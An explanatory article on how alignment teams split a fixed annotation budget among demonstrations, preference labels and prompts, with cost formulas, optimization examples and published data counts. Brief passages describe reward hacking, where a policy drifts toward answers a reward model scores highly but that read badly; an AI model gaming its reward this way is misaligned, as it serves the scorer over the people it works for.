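# Allocating a Fixed Human Feedback Budget Across the Stages of Alignment Training

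## What each kind of human feedback is for

A large language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This phase, called pretraining, makes the model fluent and well informed, but it simply continues whatever text it receives, and the continuation may be unhelpful, false or abusive. Alignment training then trains the model to behave as people want. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses three kinds of material. A demonstration is a prompt with a good response that a person has written or approved. A preference label is one judgment of which of two responses to the same prompt is better. The third kind is a prompt alone. The model produces responses to it, an automatic scorer grades them, and training pushes the model towards those with higher grades.

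People write or check much of this material, and the team paying them must divide a limited budget among the three kinds. One kind can't replace another, because each is used at a different stage of training. Each stage starts from the model the previous stage produced, so money spent on one kind changes how much the others can improve the model.

### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answers that the president is Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and advises the user to check a recent source. The user prefers GPT-4's answer. Suppose a team takes this prompt through all three stages.

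In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), an annotator reads the prompt and writes the answer that the model ought to give. The team stores prompt and answer as a pair, and training raises the probability of that answer by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the annotator's answer, and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}$ is the set of demonstrations. The policy $\pi_\theta$ is the language model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, seen as a rule for producing responses. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model produces $y$ when given $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the demonstrations. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the model learns from every token the annotator wrote.

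A demonstration is therefore a dense but narrow source of information. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, point out that SFT is mathematically a special case of reinforcement learning with an odd reward. The exact stored answer earns $1/\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ and every other answer earns zero, so an equally good answer in different words earns the same as a wrong answer such as "Jacob Zuma". The demonstration tells the model what to say, but not which of its own mistakes are worse than others.

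Preference labels supply that information. The fine-tuned model now generates two or more answers to the same prompt, and the annotator picks the better one instead of writing anything. The team stores a triple: the prompt $x$, the winner $y_w$ and the loser $y_l$. It then trains a reward model, a model that scores responses in place of a person. Usually this is a copy of the language model whose last layer outputs a single number, $R_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's parameters. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference in reward:

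$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sign $\succ$ means "is better than", $R$ is the unseen true reward and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a 50% chance and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. Training the reward model means making the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible:

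$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\big[\log\sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w)-R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

with $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ the stored set of preference labels. Adding the same constant to both scores changes nothing, so the reward model learns which answers beat which, and by how much, but has no absolute standard of quality. The assumption of chance is realistic. When Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured how often their trained labelers agreed with one another, the figure was about 73%.

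In the last stage, policy optimization, the annotator has nothing to do. The team stores only the prompt. The policy answers it, the reward model scores the answer, and training adjusts the policy to pursue

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompt}}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\phi(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

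$\mathcal{D}_{\text{prompt}}$ is the set of prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the policy itself generated the answer. The second term penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Teams need the penalty because the reward model has only learned to score answers like those the annotators compared. Its scores are less reliable for other answers, and the policy can drift towards answers that score well but read badly, a failure known as reward hacking.

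### Learning from the model's own answers

Training data is on-policy when the current policy itself produced the responses in it. Policy optimization works this way throughout, so the policy gets corrections to the mistakes it actually makes. For years the standard algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update and judges every answer against a baseline, the reward one would have expected. A second network about as large as the policy has to predict that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped the second network and introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the policy generates a group of $G$ answers, the scorer gives them rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, and each answer receives an advantage

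$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training then makes the tokens of answers with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the right one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the rewards push the policy in no direction at all. This is one form of the cold start problem, in which training stalls because the starting model almost never produces the wanted kind of response. In *DeepSeekMath* the policy generated 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

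Preference labels also work best when they are close to on-policy. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its family of chat models, describes collecting annotations in weekly batches, with new comparisons of the latest model's answers before each round of tuning. Without these new comparisons, the reward model's accuracy can fall quickly as the policy's answers change. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that demonstrations don't have this restriction, because the team applies them directly to a base model and they don't contrast the model's own answers. A team can therefore commission all its demonstrations at once, but it has to spread its preference budget over several rounds and have a working training pipeline ready when each batch arrives.

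### How DPO turns three purchases into two

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed, removes both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the objective for policy optimization above. For any reward $R$, the policy that maximizes it has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

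In words, the best policy takes the reference policy and multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward. $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless in practice. But one can solve the equation for the reward instead:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)+\log Z(x)\big].$$

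The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains the policy and no reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],\qquad h_\theta(x,y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

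Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ is a log-ratio that measures how much more likely an answer is under the policy than under the reference policy, and $\beta h_\theta(x,y)$ acts as an implicit reward. Minimizing the loss raises the winner's probability relative to the loser's, and pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the gradient.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists four steps in RLHF and notes that DPO omits the last two, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. A pipeline that ends with DPO needs no separate pool of prompts for policy optimization, because DPO uses only prompts that are already part of preference labels. The budget is therefore split two ways instead of three, between demonstrations and preference labels, and the split can be described by the demonstration share $r$, the fraction of the budget that goes to demonstrations.

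DPO is equivalent to RLHF in theory, but less so in practice. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats this equivalence as dependent on an assumption that the usual derivation leaves implicit. The two methods also use data differently, since a reward model can score any number of new answers, whereas a DPO run learns only from the pairs in its dataset. This probably explains why Meta, in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), trained its reward model on all its preference data but ran DPO only on the latest batches. With this approach, a preference label bought for DPO goes out of date sooner than one bought for a reward model.

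The two remaining kinds, demonstrations and preferences, also overlap. Meta's Llama 3 annotators could edit the winning answer, which produced a ranking of three answers (edited, chosen, rejected) and, in effect, a demonstration. When no SFT model exists to serve as the reference policy, Rafailov and colleagues make one by training on the winning answers alone, which uses those answers as demonstrations.

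### Prompts without answers still cost something

A prompt for policy optimization needs no human answer, because the policy writes the answer and the scorer grades it, but someone still has to find the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues took theirs from customers of OpenAI's API, removed near-duplicates, allowed at most 200 from any one user and filtered out personal information. Before the first of their instruction-following models existed, customers rarely submitted suitable prompts, so the team had to pay labelers to write some. The least expensive approach is to reuse prompts, as *DeepSeekMath* did by taking its 144,000 questions from the team's existing demonstration set.

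Training also needs a scorer. If it is a reward model, the team has already collected preference labels to train it. If the task has a checkable answer, a program can do the grading, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that RLHF was skipped because programs could unambiguously check the answer to every prompt in the training set, so no reward model's errors could overwhelm the training signal. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes using programs wherever an objective check exists and a learned reward model for the rest.

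Checkers can test only some properties of an answer, and some need human upkeep. For the question about South Africa, a checker could look for the right name in the answer, but somebody has to supply that name and replace it after an election. For a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with "g" (an example of Lambert's), a program can verify the letters but can't judge the quality of the poem. Open-ended prompts like this one need a reward model or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that another language model applies as judge. Writing a good rubric takes skill, so a prompt that needs no human label may still need more expert attention than a preference label does.

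### How real projects divided their data

InstructGPT (Ouyang et al., 2022), from OpenAI, is the classic case with published counts for all three kinds. Its training sets held 12,725 prompts with demonstrations, 33,207 prompts with rankings, and 31,144 prompts without human labels for policy optimization. About 40 contractors did the labeling. Even with so little data, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

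Of the prompts that people labelled for InstructGPT, 28% carried demonstrations. The share falls to between 1% and 6% if each pairwise preference counts as a separate label. Labelers ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, so the 33,207 rankings contain roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million preference labels. The number of demonstrations also depends on how they are counted, because the team built several training examples from a single labeler-written instruction by varying the worked examples in the prompt. Half of the contractors' demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter. None of these percentages is a share of spending, which depends on what each label costs.

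Meta went much further towards preferences a year later. *Llama 2* reports 27,540 demonstrations and 1,418,091 preference labels collected under Meta's own guidelines, so demonstrations made up 1.9% of the examples. The team first found that several thousand careful demonstrations worked better than millions of third-party ones, and that tens of thousands were enough for a high-quality result. It then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. Meta therefore stopped collecting demonstrations and moved the effort to comparisons, since it makes little sense to pay annotators for answers no better than the model's.

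The same report also argues, in retrospect, that annotators vary considerably in how well they write, and that SFT teaches the model their bad answers along with the good ones. The best annotator's writing therefore limits what the model can learn from SFT. People agree more when comparing answers than when writing them, and they can recognize answers better than any they could write. The argument is sensible, and its first half rests on something the team saw in its own data, but a manual look at 180 examples is a thin basis for a rule about budgets. It shows that additional demonstrations had become less useful to one model, of one generation, on ordinary chat prompts. The team did not report training the same model under several different splits, a comparison one would want to see before copying the 1.9% figure.

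Recent open recipes look very different from Llama 2's. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage makes the two-way division three-way again. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) reports that the released data for the Instruct version contains 2,152,112 SFT examples and 259,922 preference pairs. Counted by examples, demonstrations make up 89% of this data, compared with 1.9% for Llama 2.

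The source of the labels has changed, but the field has not necessarily changed its mind about demonstrations. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a fixed heuristic picked the winner in 125,000 of Olmo 3's preference pairs, GPT-4.1 judged another 125,000, and the remaining 10,000 were multi-turn conversations, also synthetic. Once models produce both demonstrations and preference labels, the number of each is no longer a good measure of where human effort went.

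*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from Amazon, takes this to its limit. The team fine-tuned a 106-billion-parameter base model on 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets and commissioned no new human annotation. They followed this with six stages of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, coding, instruction following and three kinds of tool use, and then a final stage of RLHF. They used program-verifiable rewards in the early stages and a model's softer judgments in the later ones, to give the policy less time to exploit a gameable reward. RLHF in this recipe is a finishing step for open-ended quality. It raised the win rate on a creative-writing benchmark from 38.6% to 53.0%, and on a companion set of hard prompts from 83.1% to 89.1%.

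The unit of counting matters here too, because mathematics and coding-agent examples made up 19% of the SFT samples but 49% of the tokens the model trained on. Chang and colleagues say that some of their conclusions come from experience rather than controlled comparisons, so the order of stages is better read as one that was tested than as the best one.

People are still involved in the process. The public datasets behind such recipes contain earlier human work, and no one outside the companies knows the balance of human and AI preference labels in the latest commercial models. Lambert reports that, apart from preference data, the main human effort now goes into writing prompts, which determine the range of topics a model trains on, and into tasks at the limit of what current models can do.

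## Putting prices on labels and stating the problem

Published prices for demonstrations and preference labels are scarce, and the few that researchers keep citing cover less than the citations suggest.

### The prices researchers cite

The usual figure for the cost of a human-written example is $0.50 to $1.00. It comes from *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which cites the costs of three datasets in response to the objection that its platform, on which people write examples to fool a model, is expensive. The datasets' creators reported that one validated example had cost about $0.50 for SNLI, $0.64 for MultiNLI and close to $1.00 for ANLI. In all three, a worker writes a short sentence that follows from a given text, contradicts it or does neither. A chatbot demonstration may run to several paragraphs and need some research, so it probably costs far more.

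The usual figure for the price of a human preference label is $0.67, from *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023). It is an estimate from a price list, though later papers cite it as a sum somebody paid. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification tasks, and a Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, which gives $0.67. The estimate leaves out the training of annotators and the higher pay of experts. Longer comparisons cost more, and at the same rate one with 1,000 words to read would cost $2.20. The paper puts the same label from GPT-4 at $0.06, even though the model judged every pair twice, once in each order.

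Model-written labels have since become much cheaper. In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used GPT-4o to produce training data for grade-school mathematics and paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per preference label, a ratio of about 2 to 1. For human labels, they combine the two older figures to get a ratio between 2 to 1 and 1 to 1, but dividing the demonstration prices of $0.50 and $1.00 by the preference price of $0.67 gives a range from 0.75 to 1.5. At 0.75, writing an answer is cheaper than choosing between two, which is hard to believe for answers longer than a sentence.

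### What annotators earn in 2026

Current figures are mostly hourly rates, and they vary widely. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a live listing on the job board AITraining.jobs, showed a median of $50 an hour across 3,262 advertised rates in early December 2026, with typical pay between $35 and $150. The same board's *The AI Training Rate Card* compares platforms that hire people in the United States for similar work. For law, medicine and finance, one platform advertised $300 an hour and another $24, so a buyer who looks at a single quote can misjudge the market rate by a factor of ten.

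The best-paid specialists earn more still. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports advertisements offering $400 an hour to attorneys, $170 to experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. Figures from Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce training data, are a better guide to the average. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) found postings there from $10 to $150 an hour and a stated average of $86. Mercor's website now gives an average of more than $95. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that the company pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day.

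### From a wage to a unit price

The buyer pays more than the expert's wage. Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that contractors receive 60–70% of Mercor's gross revenue, and the rest covers operating costs and profit. An expert who earns $95 an hour would then cost the customer between $136 and $158. Part of the difference pays for administration. *When you go from $2 million a month* (Brazeal and Shimozawa, 2026) describes how Mercor's accountants spent considerable time before each billing cycle checking payments against scattered records, and how project leads recorded finished tasks in a spreadsheet and issued bonuses by hand.

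Repeat labelling raises the price further. In *HRLAIF* (2024), a human preference label cost 6.3 yuan, a little under a dollar, because three annotators judged every pair. Rejected work also raises the price. Kiela and colleagues point out that annotators often fail to write examples that fool the model, and that checkers must review the attempts that seem to succeed, so each usable example costs more as models improve.

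One formula covers most of this:

$$c=\frac{w\,t\,j+v}{p\,q}.$$

Here $w$ is the hourly wage, $t$ the hours one person spends on an item, $j$ the number of people who do it, and $v$ the reviewers' wages per item. $p$ is the share of the buyer's payment that reaches workers, and $q$ is the share of items the buyer keeps. A comparison that takes a worker on $50 an hour 90 seconds costs $1.25 in wages. If three people judge each pair, the buyer discards one pair in five, and 65% of the payment reaches workers, a usable label costs $7.21.

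Expert demonstrations can be far more expensive. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article about Mercor's contractors, describes a project in which hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. Each task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. At $95 an hour, a three-hour task costs $285 in wages, and the customer pays more than $400 before review.

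Some costs don't depend on the number of labels. Somebody has to write the instructions, train the annotators and connect the deliveries to the training pipeline. Lambert puts a small contract for preference data at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects a team to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones. He thinks buyers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never reached a final model. Vendors often discount the first batches to win a customer, so the price of a pilot may be a poor guide to the price of the full order.

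### The budget as an optimization problem

Let $n_D$ be the number of demonstrations and $n_C$ the number of preference labels (comparisons), with unit prices $c_D$ and $c_C$. After fixed costs, the team has $B$ dollars left. It wants the best final model it can afford:

$$\max_{n_D,\,n_C}\;Q(n_D,n_C)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad c_D n_D+c_C n_C\le B,$$

where $Q$ is the quality of the model after all stages of training. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, state the same problem through the demonstration share of money $r$. The team spends $rB$ on demonstrations and $(1-r)B$ on the next stage, so it gets $rB/c_D$ demonstrations and $(1-r)B/c_C$ labels.

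A share of money can differ greatly from a share of examples. If a demonstration costs $\rho$ times as much as a preference label, and demonstrations make up a share $s$ of the examples, then

$$r=\frac{\rho s}{\rho s+1-s}.$$

If a quarter of the examples are demonstrations, they take a quarter of the money when all examples cost the same, 40% when a demonstration costs twice as much as each other example, and 77% when it costs ten times as much. Demonstrations were 1.9% of the examples in Llama 2, and at ten times the price they would have taken about 16% of the money. Anyone who copies a published split should first check whether it divides the examples or the money.

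The solution follows from imagining that the team moves a single dollar. One dollar buys $1/c_D$ of a demonstration, and each demonstration improves the model by $\partial Q/\partial n_D$, so the marginal return on demonstrations is the second quantity divided by $c_D$. If this is higher than the marginal return on preference labels, the team gains by taking a dollar from labels and spending it on demonstrations. The gain from such moves runs out only when

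$$\frac{1}{c_D}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_D}=\frac{1}{c_C}\frac{\partial Q}{\partial n_C}=\lambda.$$

The last dollar spent on each stage must bring the same improvement. This common value, $\lambda$, is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget constraint, and it equals the improvement the team would get from one extra dollar of total budget. Economists use the same condition to describe a shopper with a fixed income, and Raghavendra and colleagues borrow their framework from that theory of consumer choice.

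As an exception to the rule, a stage should get nothing if even its first dollar returns less than the last dollar spent elsewhere. The rule also gives the best split only when returns diminish, meaning that each additional label of one kind helps less than the one before. Fixed costs don't appear in the rule. They reduce the money left to divide and can make a stage not worth starting, but once a team has paid them, they shouldn't influence how it spends the next dollar.

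### Dividing $60,000

To get numbers out of the rule, one needs a formula for quality. Suppose the model's remaining error is

$$E=a\,n_D^{-1/2}+a\,n_C^{-1/2},$$

with the same constant $a$ in both terms. Each term halves when the team buys four times as many labels of that kind. Say the budget is $60,000, a demonstration costs $20 and a preference label costs $2. With 65% of the payment reaching workers, those prices buy about 16 minutes and a little over a minute and a half from someone on $50 an hour, which is plausible for ordinary chat data.

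Maximizing quality here means minimizing $E$. Setting the two marginal returns equal gives

$$\frac{a}{2\cdot 20}\,n_D^{-3/2}=\frac{a}{2\cdot 2}\,n_C^{-3/2}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\frac{n_C}{n_D}=10^{2/3}\approx 4.64.$$

The team should therefore buy 4.64 preference labels for every demonstration. One demonstration and its 4.64 labels cost about $29.28, so the budget pays for roughly 2,050 demonstrations and 9,510 labels. Demonstrations make up only 18% of the examples but take 68% of the money, because each one costs much more than a label.

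Other splits of the same money do worse, though some only slightly:

| Money spent on demonstrations | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Error above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 600 | 24,000 | 46% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 15,000 | 5% |
| 68% | 2,050 | 9,510 | 0% |
| 80% | 2,400 | 6,000 | 3% |
| 90% | 2,700 | 3,000 | 16% |

Spending anywhere from about 50% to 83% of the budget on demonstrations keeps the error within 5% of the minimum. Getting the prices slightly wrong therefore does little harm, but putting nearly all the money into one kind of feedback raises the error a lot. With the money split evenly, the next dollar would reduce the error 3.2 times as much if spent on demonstrations as on preference labels. A team can check for such an imbalance without a formula by training once with a few thousand dollars' worth of extra demonstrations, training again with the same value of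 extra preference labels, and comparing the results.

The assumption that both terms have the same constant matters more than small errors in the prices. If the constant for preference labels were four times as large, demonstrations would get 46% of the money instead of 68%. Nobody knows these constants before training, and they change with the task and the starting model.

### The square-root rule of survey sampling

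The exponent matters too. Write the error more generally as $a_D n_D^{-\alpha}+a_C n_C^{-\alpha}$. The same steps lead to

$$\frac{n_D}{n_C}=\left(\frac{a_D}{a_C}\cdot\frac{c_C}{c_D}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha=1$, the power on the right becomes a square root, and the number of labels of each kind is proportional to $\sqrt{a/c}$. Survey statisticians have used this result for decades. They divide a population into groups, called strata, and must decide how many people to interview in each. If stratum $h$ holds a share $W_h$ of the population, its answers have standard deviation $S_h$, and the survey interviews $n_h$ of its members, the variance of the estimated population average is

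$$\sum_h \frac{W_h^2S_h^2}{n_h}.$$

This is the additive formula with exponent 1 and $a_h=W_h^2S_h^2$. When an interview in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the best plan makes $n_h$ proportional to $W_hS_h/\sqrt{c_h}$. It assigns more interviews to a stratum that is large or whose members disagree, and fewer to one whose members are expensive to reach. Jerzy Neyman derived the equal-cost version, called Neyman allocation, in *On the Two Different Aspects of the Representative Method* (1934). William Cochran's textbook *Sampling Techniques* (1977) gives the unequal-cost version.

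Under the square-root rule, the $60,000 budget buys about 2,280 demonstrations and 7,210 preference labels, with 76% of the money going to demonstrations. An exponent of 0.1, which describes a model that improves very slowly with more data, would lower that share to 55%. A team has to estimate the exponent from trial runs, because no theorem gives it for a language model's quality after several stages of training. Survey statisticians can derive theirs, because the variance of an average of independent answers falls as $1/n$.

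Even if the two stages have different exponents, the team should spend on each stage in proportion to its exponent times its remaining error. In the original example, the exponents are equal, and demonstrations get 2.15 times as much money as preference labels because they account for 2.15 times as much of the remaining error.

### When one stage needs another

The additive formula implies that the 5,000th preference label helps just as much after 50 demonstrations as after 5,000. The cold-start effect reported by Raghavendra and colleagues contradicts this. They found that running DPO directly on a base model did little for grade-school mathematics, but spending under 10% of the budget on demonstrations first improved results by 15–20%. Their explanation is that the base model often answered in a word or a phrase, and preference training alone failed to teach it the step-by-step format.

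The formula also gets the effect of budget size wrong. With equal exponents, it gives the same shares for a $6,000 budget as for a $6 million one. But in the same experiments, demonstrations alone worked best below 1,000 examples, and the best share for preference labels grew with the budget. Unequal exponents would make the shares shift this way, but only gradually.

Requiring a minimum number of demonstrations, $n_D\ge m$, fixes both faults. Here $m$ is the number the model needs before preference labels start to work. If the unconstrained answer already exceeds $m$, nothing changes. Otherwise the team buys exactly $m$ demonstrations and spends the rest on labels, even though, under the additive formula, the last few demonstrations add less than the labels the same money would buy.

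Suppose that $m$ is 1,000 and prices are as before. A team with less than $20,000 can't reach the minimum, so it should spend everything on demonstrations. With $24,000, it should buy 1,000 demonstrations and 2,000 preference labels, which puts 83% of the money into demonstrations. The uncorrected formula gives 820 and 3,800. From about $29,300 upwards, the minimum no longer affects the split, and the demonstration share stays at 68%. The share therefore falls from 100% to 68% as the budget grows, which is the same direction of change that Raghavendra and colleagues measured.

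A sharp threshold is a simplification, since models probably acquire a format gradually. To reflect this, one can replace $n_C$ in the formula with $g(n_D)\,n_C$, where $g$ rises from 0 to 1 as demonstrations accumulate. Each demonstration then helps both directly and by making every preference label more useful. In either version, a team that tests extra preference labels on a model with too few demonstrations will measure a return near zero and may conclude that the labels are worthless, even though they would help after more demonstrations.

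The additive formula also errs in the other direction, giving an infinite error when a team buys no preference labels, even though a model trained on demonstrations alone can be usable. Adding a constant to $n_C$ fixes this and also means that the optimal allocation can include no preference labels when the budget is small.

### Prompts as a third purchase

In a pipeline that ends with policy optimization, prompts need a term and a price of their own:

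$$E=a_D n_D^{-1/2}+a_C n_C^{-1/2}+a_P n_P^{-1/2},\qquad c_D n_D+c_C n_C+c_P n_P\le B.$$

The equal-return rule now applies to demonstrations, preference labels and prompts. If the constants are equal and a suitable prompt with its checker or rubric costs $5, the $60,000 buys about 1,430 demonstrations, 6,650 preference labels and 3,610 prompts. Prompts take 30% of the money. The rest goes to demonstrations and labels in the same proportion as before, because the additive formula has no interaction between stages.

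The real interactions are stronger here than in the two-way case. Policy optimization with a reward model needs enough preference labels to make the scores trustworthy, so $n_C$ has its own minimum. If a program grades every answer, the label term disappears and that money can be spent elsewhere. Demonstrations still matter then because of the cold start problem.

Prices for this third kind vary at least as much as those for the other two. Reused prompts cost almost nothing. Reinforcement learning environments, in which a model works on a task inside software that can check the outcome, are at the other extreme. In a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on such environments within a year.

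Computing costs also stop being negligible when policy optimization involves long tasks. Wang and colleagues reasonably leave compute out of the budget, since they measured $0.00002 to $0.0003 of training compute per example on models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, thousands of times less than even the old prices for human labels. But if an agent makes 100 to 1,000 attempts at a coding task, and each attempt costs $0.10 to $1, the compute for one prompt costs $10 to $1,000. That amount belongs in $c_P$, and a team that counts only its payments to people will buy too many prompts.

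## Splitting the budget between demonstrations and preference labels

One way to estimate the unknown constants behind the equal-return rule is to train the same model under several splits and compare the results. Raghavendra and colleagues did this in more than 1,000 training runs, using Llama and Qwen base models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and total budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples. They tested demonstration shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, measured by number of examples rather than by cost.

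Each run trained a model on one task, first on demonstrations and then on preference labels, and tested it on the same task:

| Task | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Reddit posts with summaries | People's choices between two summaries | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference summary |
| Helpfulness | The highest-rated answer to each prompt in the HelpSteer datasets | The highest-rated answer against the lowest-rated | GPT-4o compares the output with a reference answer |
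| Instruction following | Examples from the open Tülu 3 collection | Pairs from the same collection | IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can check |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems | Pairs of a small model's solutions, which GPT-4o scored | Accuracy on GSM8K's test questions |

Most runs used DPO for the preference stage. Some used Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and the results followed a similar pattern. To make so many runs practical, the team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They assumed that prompts cost nothing. They also never used the same prompt in both stages, because doing so in early runs produced worse models.

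### How the best share changes with the budget

Below about 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on demonstrations gave the best models. Above that, combining demonstrations with preference labels worked better, and the best share of preference labels usually rose with the budget. For larger budgets, Raghavendra and colleagues suggest about three preference labels per demonstration. Mathematics was a partial exception, since even the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

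A poor split could waste most of a budget. On summarization, helpfulness and mathematics, models trained on 5,000 examples, 25% of them demonstrations, did as well as models trained on 20,000 examples, 75% of them demonstrations. The larger set had more of both kinds of data, with 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference labels compared with 1,250 and 3,750 in the smaller set. If a demonstration costs $20 and a preference label $2, the smaller set costs $32,500 and the larger one $310,000.

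The additive formula from the $60,000 example can't explain this, because it predicts half as much error for the larger set. Perhaps demonstrations stop helping after the first thousand or so. This would be unsurprising in mathematics, since GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions and a set of 15,000 demonstrations must include two answers to many of them.

The other possibility is that too many demonstrations leave less for later training to improve. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) found signs of this in models trained from scratch, where the additional gain from reinforcement learning shrank as the number of SFT examples rose from 50,000 to 400,000. The comparison between 5,000 and 20,000 examples doesn't show which explanation is correct, but either way the team with the larger budget should have stopped buying demonstrations much earlier.

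The threshold of 1,000 examples is less certain than the general trend. With 1,000 examples, 25% of them used for SFT, DPO makes only about 94 updates in two passes over its data at 16 examples per update. Its learning rate was also a tenth of the rate for SFT, a common choice because DPO is easily unstable. Preference labels may therefore have done worse at small budgets partly because the model had hardly begun to learn from them, and more passes might have helped.

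Results at this scale are also noisy. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same four tasks and five shares, but included newer models. Below 5,000 examples, the ranking of the shares changed from one budget to the next, most visibly for instruction following on Llama and mathematics on Qwen. Above 5,000, results were more stable, and many different splits gave nearly the same result.

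That partly qualifies the advice to keep shifting towards preference labels. At a large budget, the best split may well include more of them, but a team that misses it by 25 percentage points usually loses little. The largest losses are at the extremes, and the worst comes from buying no demonstrations at all.

### The cold start

Without demonstrations, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any of the four tasks. The larger models eventually improved at summarization and instruction following, but only modestly at mathematics. To find out how many demonstrations it takes to avoid this, Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fixed budget of 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 (10%), 100 (1%) or none were demonstrations. They ran the test with both DPO and KTO.

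In mathematics, a small number of demonstrations made a large difference under both methods, and less than 10% of the budget was enough for the 15–20% gain on GSM8K. Instruction following improved more gradually.

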